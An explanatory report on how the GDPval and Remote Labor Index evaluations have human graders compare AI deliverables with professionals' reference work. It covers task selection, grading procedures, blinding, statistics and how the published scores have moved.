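# How professionals grade AI work against human work across occupations

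## What these evaluations compare and what score they report

Since 2025, several research groups have used much the same method to test AI systems on producing finished professional work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a set of product animations. A professional supplies a piece of work and the request it answered. An AI system makes its own version from the same request. People who know the field then look at both and decide which is better, or whether a client would accept the AI's version.

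The two main evaluations of this kind are *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GDPval in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations. In October, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects.

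Both start from a brief, the written request for a piece of work together with any input files. A deliverable is the set of finished files that someone submits in response. Graders, also called evaluators, annotators or raters, judge the AI's deliverable against the professional's, which is called the reference deliverable. OpenAI's team calls the input files "reference files", but these are material for doing the job and are separate from the reference deliverable.

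### Why people do the grading

Most tests of AI systems have an answer key. MMLU, an older benchmark, asks exam questions in dozens of subjects, and a program checks the model's choices against the right answers. SWE-bench gives the model software bugs to fix, and a program runs tests on the repaired code. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents GDPval as a further step in this progression, but GDPval's tasks have no answer key. Ten competent lawyers would write ten different briefs from the same case file, and several would be good. The reference deliverable is therefore only one of many acceptable answers, and an AI deliverable can differ from it on every page and still be as good.

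File formats also make grading harder. GDPval tasks involve spreadsheets, slide decks, photos, audio, video, engineering drawings and customer support conversations, and one task often requires more than one of these. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* describes a task in which a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable winding system and delivers a 3D model and a PowerPoint presentation. A grader has to examine the model from different angles, read the slides, and check whether both describe the same bench. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues built a web viewer that displays dozens of formats, but they still had to exclude some kinds of work, including desktop applications, because the viewer could not show the result.

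The designers also concluded that automated systems could not yet do this grading, since it often requires learning on the job, complex computer use and examining mixed media at length. Scale AI's public results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still gave the same reason in July 2026. This is the designers' judgment, and neither source reports testing an automated grader (an AI model that judges the work in place of a person) on these projects. OpenAI built and tested one for GDPval. It agreed with human graders somewhat less often than they agreed with one another, and OpenAI does not use it to replace them.

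Graders on GDPval often weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness, Patwardhan and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper. These qualities can affect whether the work is usable. One GDPval task, printed in full in Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval*, puts the AI in the place of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierge must use a document of steps and a document of screenshots to write a procedure for booking members' accommodation, and deliver it as a PDF. A program could confirm that the file is a PDF and perhaps that every step is there. But the brief also requires the procedure to be "easy to follow" and "professionally branded". Colleagues at the desk will use it as their official reference, so it fails if they cannot follow it, even if every step is correct.

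Mazeika and colleagues asked graders for a single overall judgment, as reviewers of papers and grant applications give. In preliminary work they had tried rubrics, which are lists of criteria written in advance that a grader marks one by one. They gave them up because a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, where the client's wishes are hard to write down.

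### One project from brief to verdict

In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wants animations to market a new design of wireless earbuds. The client requests five short clips that show the silicone tips, a stem that comes off so the user can replace the battery, a sleek charging case, and the left and right markings. The client provides five images, which show the earbuds from the back, front and top, the battery mechanism, and the case. The client wants the clips as MP4 videos, along with 3D models of the earbuds and case in a format that other 3D software can open.

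A professional made these clips and models, which served as the reference deliverable. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, received the same brief and images and was instructed to produce the files without asking questions.

The grader reads the brief, then goes through the professional's files to see what the finished job looks like, and then opens the AI's. Training materials told graders to judge the work as a reasonable client would, and to forgive a minor flaw in the AI's work if the professional's had a similar one. Checking that there are five clips takes seconds. Checking that the earbuds match the photographs in every clip takes a careful look. Judging whether the battery swap comes across clearly enough to sell the product depends on experience and partly on taste. To find out whether another animator could work with the 3D models, the grader has to open and inspect them, because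 a clip can look fine even when the model behind it is badly built.

GPT-5 failed this job, and Mazeika and colleagues print its attempt among their examples of unsuccessful work. Manus, a commercial AI agent, succeeded at a smaller job, most of which an image generator can do. It had to make two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that combined supplied pictures of dishes with a fixed discount text and a coupon code.

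GDPval works the same way until the last step. Its graders make pairwise comparisons, in which they judge which of two deliverables for the same brief is better, or whether they tie. No label shows which one a person made, but the blinding is imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but didn't edit the contents, and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Remote Labor Index grading isn't blind, because graders need to know which deliverable is the reference.

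In both evaluations, graders compare the AI's first submission with a professional's finished work. For most Remote Labor Index projects, a client had paid for the professional's work. Nobody sees how the AI worked, and the AI can't revise its submission. OpenAI concedes that this leaves out much of real work. For example, a lawyer might have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right document.

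### The two evaluations side by side

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which human graders judged a public set of 220 | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Field covered | 44 occupations with mostly digital tasks, in nine sectors of the US economy | 23 categories of work from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with much video, design, audio and 3D modelling |
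| Who grades | Professionals from the occupation in question | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Question put to the grader | Which of these unlabelled deliverables better fulfils the request? | Does the AI deliverable satisfy the brief at least as well as the human one, so that a reasonable client would accept it? |
| Name of the score | Win-or-tie rate | Automation rate |

The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI deliverable to be better than or as good as the human one. The automation rate is the share of projects in which graders judge the AI deliverable to be at least as good as the human one and acceptable to a reasonable client.

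At launch, the best score on GDPval was 47.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the best on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, by Manus. The best scores have since risen to roughly 74% on GDPval, according to the GDPval team's 2026 poster, and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale AI's results page in July 2026.

Part of the gap arises because graders answer different questions. GDPval graders compare two deliverables with each other, so the winner may not be good enough to use and the loser may still be acceptable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals review deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. The Remote Labor Index adds a minimum standard, and a deliverable fails if the client would not accept it.

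The tasks differ even more. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average, while a Remote Labor Index project takes 28.9 hours. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing from the index because AI systems could already do many such projects. Neither team put its question to graders of the other's tasks, so the published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the tasks. The tasks probably account for most of it, at least at launch, because many of the AI deliverables for the index would have lost under GDPval's question too. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, and they mention an 8-second video where the brief had asked for 8 minutes.

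The name "automation rate" can also mislead, because it is a share of these 240 projects, which exclude tutoring, team projects and anything else that depends on dealing with a client. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an AI could reach 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work left out.

### What decides how far to trust a score

Each of these percentages combines many individual opinions. How far a reader can trust it depends on whether the graders agree with each other, have time to examine the work, and notice defects that aren't obvious.

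Inter-grader agreement is how often two graders give the same deliverable the same verdict. It matters most for scores in the middle of the range. An AI whose work was as good as a professional's would have a win-or-tie rate near 50%, but graders who could not tell the deliverables apart and guessed would produce about the same rate. Published agreement is 71% for GDPval and 94.4% for the Remote Labor Index, but these figures are not directly comparable. When nearly every AI deliverable fails, two graders who almost always answer "fail" will agree most of the time, even if they grade carelessly. Statisticians therefore also compute chance-corrected agreement, which is the agreement beyond what two graders would reach by voting at random with the same overall frequencies.

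Graders took over an hour on average to make a GDPval comparison, but 11.4 minutes to evaluate an AI deliverable for the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues defend the shorter reviews because AI deliverables in 2025 often had glaring errors, and a short review is surely enough for a truncated video. They also expected grading to take longer as the work improved. The top automation rate is now about six times what it was at launch, so more of the deliverables presumably need a longer review.

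Hidden defects are the hardest of the three to study, because neither agreement between graders nor time spent grading reveals them. If a tidy spreadsheet has one wrong formula, two graders who both miss it will agree perfectly, and an hour spent on the layout won't help them find it. The direct way to study such defects is to plant errors in deliverables and measure the miss rate, which is the share of defective deliverables (or of individual defects) that a reviewer fails to flag.

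Neither team reports such a test of its graders, though Mazeika and colleagues came closest. They checked by hand every AI deliverable that graders had passed. Two of them also regraded a random sample from 50 projects to look for work that graders had wrongly failed, and found none. These checks are decent protection against carelessness but weaker protection against hidden defects, because the people checking had no list of the actual defects.

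## The tasks, the human reference work and the graders

### How OpenAI's team chose the work in GDPval

To choose GDPval's occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they selected the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. Retail trade had only four, so the total is 44. To decide which occupations are mostly digital, they had the OpenAI model GPT-4o label every task on the US Department of Labor's list for each occupation as digital or not. They kept an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Registered nurses scored 81%, even though they work largely at the bedside, and counter and rental clerks scored 64%. GDPval therefore covers the desk work within these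 occupations, such as writing a nurse's care plan.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. They needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The team accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each occupation had at least five qualified professionals, who drew on their own past work and usually wrote several tasks each. There were about 30 tasks per occupation, so the standard for good work in each one came from a small number of people.

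An OpenAI model first flagged obvious problems in the tasks, such as a missing file or work that looked like it would take only five minutes. Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could do it with the material provided. A third reviewer revised the task with its writer until it was good enough. Most of the reviewers had started as task writers.

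The graders later rated how clearly the briefs described the work, and called 89% well specified, 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified. So when an AI system failed, it had usually received a fair description of the job.

### How the Remote Labor Index team bought its projects

Mazeika and colleagues bought copies of completed work. They advertised on Upwork in each eligible category and recruited 358 freelancers, who averaged 89 earlier jobs and 2,341 hours on the platform. The freelancers supplied past projects, each with its brief, input files and finished deliverable, and received between $15 and $200 per project, with an average of $41. The original jobs had cost $632.60 on average.

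The team cut 550 projects to 240. It removed those with missing material, those that depended on contact with a client, and those in formats its web viewer couldn't display. It also replaced company names and logos and rewrote every brief to a common layout, keeping the client's wording where possible. A minority of the final projects came from other sources, mainly work the team found online and got permission to use.

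The freelancers reported a mean of 28.9 hours per project but a median of 11.5, because a few jobs took hundreds of hours. GDPval's times are skewed in the same way. OpenAI's team usually cites an average of seven hours, but the paper's appendix lists a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five for the 220 open tasks. By the medians, a Remote Labor Index project takes about twice as long as a GDPval task, a smaller gap than the means suggest. The people who did the work reported all of these times, though reviewers checked GDPval's and sometimes corrected them.

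### What the exclusions do to the scores

Besides content writing, Mazeika and colleagues dropped business writing and sales copy from the index. Leaving out work AI can already do is reasonable for tracking progress, since a project every system passes doesn't help tell systems apart. But it makes the automation rate a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. If the team had kept 60 writing projects and the best system at launch had completed 45 of them, in addition to its six other successes, it would have scored 51 out of 300, or 17% instead of 2.5%, with no change in its abilities. On the same assumptions, the leading system on Scale AI's page in July 2026 would have scored about 28% instead of 15.8%.

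Other exclusions could instead raise AI systems' scores. The index also leaves out tutoring, customer support and project management, which an AI system working alone from a written brief might do badly. It excludes most legal work because of the personal information involved, leaving only corporate and contract law. Nobody has measured how AI systems would do on the excluded categories under the index's standard, so the net effect is unknown.

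For GDPval, OpenAI's team left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal information or communication with other people. These exclusions probably raise the AI scores, because a professional picks up much of this over years in a job and an AI system that gets only the brief cannot.

An experiment with shorter briefs gives some support for this. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find data in the input files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The team used an earlier version of the task set, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to the published scores. A professional new to the task would probably have done worse with the short brief too, but the experiment had no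 human control to measure by how much.

Each occupation supplies five of the open tasks, so all occupations count equally towards the headline score. They count equally even though US general and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion. Win rates differ a lot between occupations, so weighting by total pay would give a different score from the same verdicts. AI systems did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so a set with more long tasks would have produced lower scores.

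### Who the graders are

OpenAI's team used LinkedIn postings and direct outreach to recruit additional professionals to grade the GDPval deliverables, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. Candidates went through a résumé check, an AI-assisted interview and a questionnaire about their occupation. They needed fluent English and at least four years of full-time experience in that occupation, and about 10% of applicants passed. The professionals came mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and earned at least $40 an hour. None of the paper's authors graded the deliverables.

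Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how many graders took part, how many worked on each occupation or how much experience they had beyond the four-year minimum. The 14-year average describes the task writers. The number of graders per occupation matters because each person's tastes carry over from one verdict to the next. In the main comparison, each model produced three deliverables per task and three different people graded each one, which makes 45 verdicts per model in each occupation. As few as three people could have supplied all 45. If they all disliked long reports, that would affect every score in the occupation.

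It's also unclear how closely the graders' specialities matched the tasks. Lawyers graded lawyers' work, but a patent lawyer might miss a mistake in a divorce case that a divorce lawyer would spot.

Less is known about the Remote Labor Index graders. Mazeika and colleagues call them "trained workers and subject experts", while Scale AI calls them "trained experts" and says that judging the projects, such as checking whether an architectural plan is correct, requires someone who knows the field. Neither source reports what share of the graders practised the trade they were judging or how the team assigned graders to projects, so it is unclear whether architects judged the architectural plans.

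The graders' expertise matters more as AI deliverables improve and their faults become harder to spot. Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to agree less as AI deliverables became more complex, and suggested more experienced graders as one remedy. This implies that the original graders could have been more experienced.

### Where the reference deliverables come from

In both evaluations, the person who supplied the brief also supplied the reference deliverable. This ensures that the brief matches a job someone has finished, but it may also give the human work an advantage.

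A financial analyst might base a GDPval task on a forecast she once built for her manager. She knows that the manager wanted a cautious estimate and always read the summary page first. If she leaves this out of the brief, her own deliverable will still reflect it, but another analyst or an AI system would have to guess. A grader who doesn't know the manager's preferences either may still recognise the cautious estimate and strong summary as good practice and prefer her version.

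The reviews must have removed some of this advantage, since one reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could do the task with the context provided. But the reviewer judged this by reading the task, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't report that anyone tested it by having a second professional do the work.

Mazeika and colleagues had a related problem. In some of their projects, the freelancer's reference deliverable contained extra features that the final brief didn't request, so they added notes telling graders to ignore them. Fewer than 20 projects have grader notes of any kind, so this affects only a small part of the index.

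Remote Labor Index references had to be good enough for a reasonable client to accept, and real clients had already paid for most of them. The freelancers also chose which past work to offer, and presumably left out their worst. GDPval's references had no such market test. The writers based them on real work, but had to leave out confidential material and sometimes replace it with fictional data. Professionals rated the overall quality of the open tasks at 4.47 out of 5, but there is no separate published rating of the human deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates don't allow for unsatisfactory human deliverables.

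The two sets of human work also come from different levels of the labour market. GDPval values its human work at $361 for 404 minutes, or about $54 an hour, based on median US wages. The average Remote Labor Index project comes to about $22 an hour. Pay is a rough guide to quality, especially since freelancers may live in countries with lower wages. Still, "as good as a professional" means as good as a senior, carefully selected employee in GDPval and an experienced Upwork freelancer in the Remote Labor Index.

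### What a second professional would score

People often take 50% on GDPval as the point where AI matches human professionals. To check this, one would give the same brief to a second professional and have graders compare the result with the reference. Neither the GDPval team nor the Remote Labor Index team reports such a comparison. The Remote Labor Index has a "human baseline" of 1,000 on its Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, but Mazeika and colleagues assigned that score to the reference deliverables by definition, and no second group of freelancers took part.

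Some simple algebra shows why the answer needn't be 50%. Let *t* be the share of comparisons that end in a tie. Let *a* be the reference's advantage, meaning the share of comparisons it wins minus the share that the second professional wins. The second professional's win-or-tie rate is then

(1 + *t* − *a*) / 2

If the two professionals are equally good and the reference has no advantage, *a* is zero. With 10% ties, the second professional then scores 55%, because the win-or-tie rate counts every tie in the challenger's favour. If the reference has a 20-point advantage and the tie rate is the same, the second professional scores 45%. Both values are plausible, and Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% at launch falls between them, so the AI could have been slightly worse or slightly better than a second professional.

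The advantage is probably positive, because the reference's author knew the background to the task and had passed a demanding selection process. A typical member of the occupation, rather than one from the top tenth of applicants, might score well below 50%. But the advantage could also be negative, because the writers each produced several tasks, and a second professional who knew that graders would compare the two deliverables might try harder.

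This uncertainty matters less for the systems at the top of the current rankings. A second professional who was no better than the reference's author could match the best score of roughly 74% only if nearly half of the comparisons ended in ties. So the leading systems probably beat a second professional on these tasks, with this question and these graders. This doesn't establish whether the graders reward the right things.

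The missing comparison wouldn't be very expensive. A second set of human deliverables for all 220 open tasks would cost about $79,000 before grading, based on OpenAI's estimate of $361 per task. It would cost somewhat more if the professionals were as senior as the original ones.

The Remote Labor Index has the same gap. A second freelancer would surely score below a 100% automation rate, since clients sometimes reject freelance work, but nobody knows how far below.

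### When maintainers judged human code by the same standard

The closest thing to a human baseline comes from a software study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Pull requests (PRs), also called patches, are proposed changes to a program's code. In an open-source project, maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide which patches to merge into the main version.

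METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches for the same kinds of issues. Maintainers had already approved and merged all 47 human patches. METR told the reviewers that some patches came from people, but not which ones. The reviewers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes.

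The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, rejecting about 15 of 47, even though their own projects had already merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches seem to have been close to acceptable, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR concludes that personal judgment plays a role in the last step before acceptance.

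To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning half the human rate. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below their scores on the benchmark's automated tests before the adjustment and 24.2 points below afterwards, so holding human work to the same standard removed almost a third of the gap. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that didn't fix the problem.

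The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and looked at old issues, perhaps with stricter standards than when the patches first came in, which would make the human rate too low. But they may have recognised some of the patches, which would make it too high. The adjustment also corrects only for good work that reviewers reject, not for bad work that they accept.

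METR also cautions that the AI models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback before anyone merges it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have much the same imbalance.

METR's result applies more naturally to the Remote Labor Index, whose graders also decide whether work is acceptable. If they passed only 68% of deliverables from a second group of freelancers, the leading AI system's 15.8% would be about 23% of the human rate. But the human rate for freelance projects may differ from 68%. Remote Labor Index graders are told to forgive flaws that the reference shares, which could make them more lenient than the maintainers and raise the rate. However, no client would have approved the second group's work yet, so it might do worse than METR's human patches, which had all passed review once before.

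## How verdicts are made and turned into a published score

To turn graders' verdicts into a percentage, a team has to decide how many people judge each deliverable, how to handle disagreements and how to count ties. OpenAI's team and the Remote Labor Index team made different choices at almost every step.

### Nine comparisons per GDPval task

A GDPval grader reads the brief and its input files, opens two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks them. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked graders for detailed written reasons. These don't affect the score, but the team later grouped them to find out why each model lost.

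A single ranking can contain several comparisons. If a grader puts one model's spreadsheet first, the professional's second and another model's third, the first model has a win against the human work and the other has a loss.

Each model attempts each of the 220 open tasks three times, and three graders judge each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

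Repeating the comparison reduces the effect of differences between a model's runs and of unusually harsh or lenient graders. But all nine comparisons use the same human deliverable, so if the professional did that job badly, the AI has an advantage in all nine.

Every vote counts separately, even when graders disagree about the same deliverable. This may explain why Patwardhan and colleagues write, directly after the 47.6%, that AI deliverables matched or beat the human ones in "just over half the tasks". Both can be true if a task counts as matched or beaten when the AI wins or ties at least five of its nine comparisons. For example, if an AI wins or ties five of nine on 120 tasks and three of nine on another 100, it has matched or beaten the professional on 55% of the tasks, but its win-or-tie rate is 45%. The team doesn't explain how it counted tasks, so this is a guess.

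The paper seems to use "win rate" in two senses. A table of possible time and cost savings lists win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate there as how often graders rate the AI deliverable better than the human one, which would leave out ties. But they also call their headline scores "win rates", and those include ties. The best headline score was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1, so GPT-5's win-or-tie rate must be between 39.0% and 47.6%, and its two rates differ by at most 8.6 percentage points.

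The models didn't all work under the same conditions. OpenAI's team ran Claude through Anthropic's own app so that it could use a new feature for creating files, and ran OpenAI's models with web search and a tool for running code. The launch ranking therefore compares models together with their tools.

### What gives the AI's work away

Grok's habit of naming itself was the clearest clue to the source of a GDPval deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Claude often wrote in the first person. Formatting faults could also have identified a model. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares before the team wrote a prompt to prevent them, and a grader who had seen the squares in two or three files would probably have recognised the next one.

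For the win-or-tie rate, whether a grader can tell AI work from human work matters much more than whether they can tell Claude from Grok. Some professionals may mark down work they believe an AI made, perhaps because they resent AI or have learned to distrust it. Others may grade it more generously because they are impressed that a machine could do the job at all.

Even a modest grading bias could matter when a score is near 50%. Suppose graders recognised the AI's work in half of all comparisons, and in a tenth of those gave it a loss where they would otherwise have given a win or a tie. This would lower the AI's score by five percentage points, so without the bias Claude Opus 4.1 would have scored 52.6% instead of 47.6%. Both rates are invented, and the bias could equally favour the AI.

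Researchers sometimes check the blinding of a drug trial by asking patients which treatment they think they received. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI don't report asking graders which deliverable they thought a person had made. The answers would be hard to interpret, because a grader who finds a ridiculous error may guess that an AI made the deliverable, and the error would then have led to both the guess and the verdict. A better test would be to have an editor put both deliverables into the same house style, then grade the edited versions and compare the verdicts with those on the originals.

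The team did not edit style or content because it wanted to judge the deliverables as the models had produced them. That's reasonable, since a customer would receive the em dashes and black squares too. But it means the scores mix graders' opinions of the work with their opinions of AI.

### The Remote Labor Index's pass mark

Graders on the Remote Labor Index, who know which deliverable the professional made, choose one of three ratings and give written reasons:

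1. The AI deliverable doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for 2 and is also better overall than the reference.

The automation rate counts ratings of 2 and 3 as passes. The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep personal taste out of the verdict. An animator who hates a clip's colour scheme should still pass it if an ordinary client would happily pay for the clip.

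The scale has no rating for an AI deliverable, such as a logo, that is slightly worse than the professional's but good enough for a client to accept. Rating 2 doesn't fit because the work doesn't match the reference, and rating 1 doesn't fit because the client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues don't discuss this case, so graders presumably settled it for themselves. It can't have come up often at launch, when so many of the deliverables were incomplete or poor, but it must come up more often as the work improves.

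Graders also forgive minor flaws that the reference shares, within what the team calls a "zone of acceptable error". This is fair in that graders don't hold the AI to a standard the professional didn't meet, but it makes the standard vary from project to project. An AI has an easier job on a project whose client accepted rough work than on one where the freelancer was meticulous.

The training materials warned graders about faults common in AI work, such as pixel images where the client needs vector graphics, unreadable text inside pictures, and a building or product whose appearance changes between files. The warnings help graders find real problems quickly. But because graders already know which files are the AI's, the warnings also make them more suspicious of those files. If this creates a bias, it probably lowers the AI's score.

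Three people judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues describe using two graders and adding a third only if the first two disagree. Both procedures give the same pass-or-fail verdict, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

Majority voting matters most when nearly everything fails. Suppose 234 of the 240 deliverables deserve to fail, and a single grader wrongly passes one in 50 of those. That grader would add about five false passes to the six real ones and nearly double the score. If three graders make such mistakes independently, at least two of them will wrongly pass the same deliverable only about once in 850, so a majority vote would produce about 0.3 false passes on average. The mistakes won't be fully independent, because several graders can miss the defects in an attractive deliverable. The team also checked every pass by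 hand, which gave some further protection against false passes.

Its protection against wrongly failed work was weaker. The regrading of 50 projects found no work that had been wrongly failed, and Mazeika and colleagues calculate from this, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such mistakes is at most 5.8%. That limit is more than twice the top score at launch. If graders had wrongly failed 5.8% of Manus's 234 unsuccessful deliverables, Manus should have had about 14 more passes and an automation rate of about 8%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule it out.

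The automation rate counts a $20 job the same as a $10,000 one. To account for price, Mazeika and colleagues also add up what the professionals charged for the projects each AI completed. The six projects Manus completed were 2.5% of the set, but they had cost $1,720, only 1.2% of the $143,991 total. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects, but Sonnet's had cost $1,280 and Grok's $858.

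### Comparing one AI with another

A score near zero can hide progress. An AI that used to submit corrupted files and now submits mediocre videos has improved a lot, but may still fail every project. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation, in which graders compared two AI deliverables for the same project, using the professional's work as a guide.

The graders judged which of two deliverables was closer to one that a reasonable client would accept, and which had the higher overall quality. They could call a tie on either question. Only the first answer counted if either AI had failed the project, and only the second if both had succeeded. If one grader preferred the first deliverable, another the second and a third neither, the result was a draw. The team chose projects and pairs of AIs at random, and compared each pair on at least ten projects, with a median of 25.

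The team combined these results with the human-against-AI verdicts and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a single strength for each competitor. It expressed the strengths on the Elo scale, where the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400))

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. Two competitors with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Every AI's rating is relative to the professionals' fixed 1,000.

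Manus had the highest AI rating at launch, 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 411. That 98-point gap means graders should have preferred Manus's work about 64% of the time. The automation rates alone, six projects against two, are too small to support much of a ranking. The Elo comparisons separate the systems better because every project contributes information, even when both AIs fail it.

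The ratings are less useful for measuring how far AI work is from human work. The published Elo scores don't match the automation rates, although Mazeika and colleagues call the two "fully compatible" because the automation rate is the chance of a win or tie against the human baseline. Manus was rated 491 points below the professionals, which by the Elo formula means a 5.6% chance of success, more than double its actual 2.5%. A 2.5% chance would put it about 636 points below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating implies 3.3%, but it completed only 0.8% of the projects. Some step in the fitting seems to have pulled the AI ratings towards the human one, and the team's description of its method doesn't explain this. The ratings are fine for comparing AIs with each other, but the automation rate is a better guide to how often an AI matches a professional.

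### Why 47.6% and 2.5% could both be right

The two launch scores come from different systems, but the gap is just as wide for GPT-5, which was tested in both evaluations. It won or tied at least 39% of its GDPval comparisons and completed four of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects (1.7%).

The greater length of the index's projects doesn't seem to be what makes it hard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the AI systems' success rates didn't fall, and if anything rose slightly, on projects that had taken the professional longer. For example, a skilled person may quickly transcribe music that an AI can't, while an AI can write in minutes code that takes a person hours. On GDPval, scores did fall with task length, so length may matter for some kinds of work.

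The kind of work explains more of the gap between results on the index and on GDPval. At launch, the AI systems' few successes on the index were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. They did badly at architecture, games and websites, where a worker has to look at the result or try it out to check it. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. That description is a little too narrow, since GDPval also includes engineering designs and video. But documents, spreadsheets and slides are much more common in GDPval than in the index, and the AI systems of 2025 were much better at them.

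The difference between the graders' questions probably matters less than it seems. If GDPval also required work that a client would accept, an AI would lose only the wins and ties where its work was unusable. Those should be rare, because the human's work would have to be about as bad, and the professionals were chosen carefully.

GDPval's scores would have been much higher if graders had judged only whether the work was acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues report that in the review of GPT-5's losing deliverables, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" and 23% favoured GPT-5 after all. The remaining 48% or so were for acceptable but weaker work, so on these figures about 71% of the losing deliverables were usable. If the winning and tied ones were usable too, GPT-5 would have scored a little over 80%. Requiring acceptable work therefore can't by itself explain a score as low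 as 2.5%.

Missing parts may have a bigger effect. A GDPval grader weighs a missing part against everything else, so an excellent report without its appendix can still beat a dull one that has it. On the index, a deliverable that lacks something essential fails, however good the rest is. The training materials told graders to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable.

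This makes projects with many parts harder to pass. If an AI has an 80% chance of getting each part right, and the parts succeed or fail independently, it will complete a job with five essential parts, like the five earbud clips, 33% of the time, and one with ten parts 11% of the time. Half or more of the open GDPval tasks ask for a single file. One file can also have many parts, but a video project with its source files, or a set of plans with matching 3D views, gives an AI more ways to fail completely.

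The most plausible explanation is that unfamiliar kinds of work and strict treatment of missing parts produced most of the gap, with the wording of the question contributing less than either. For a direct test, GDPval graders could apply the Remote Labor Index scale to deliverables they have already ranked. This would require no new deliverables from AI or humans.

### How the scores have moved

OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time on GDPval, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The best score in the GDPval team's 2026 poster is roughly 74%.

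Later GDPval scores are comparable with the 47.6% only if people from the occupations did the grading. Anyone can get a GDPval score from OpenAI's public grading service, but an AI model gives the verdicts. The service also can't grade 12 of the 220 open tasks, because some need internet access and others need software it can't run, so its scores cover a different set of tasks.

GDPval scores also become less informative as they approach 100%. If an AI already wins 95% of comparisons, the next version can gain at most 5 percentage points, even if it is far better. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverables with those of a strong AI model when this happens, so that there is always room for a higher score. The score would then no longer compare AI with people, and 50% would mean only that the two models were equally good.

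Scale AI's leaderboard for the Remote Labor Index shows the rise in more detail. These are some of the leading systems, with the number of successful projects for each and a range that allows for chance, which the next part explains.

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2% to 7% |
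| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |

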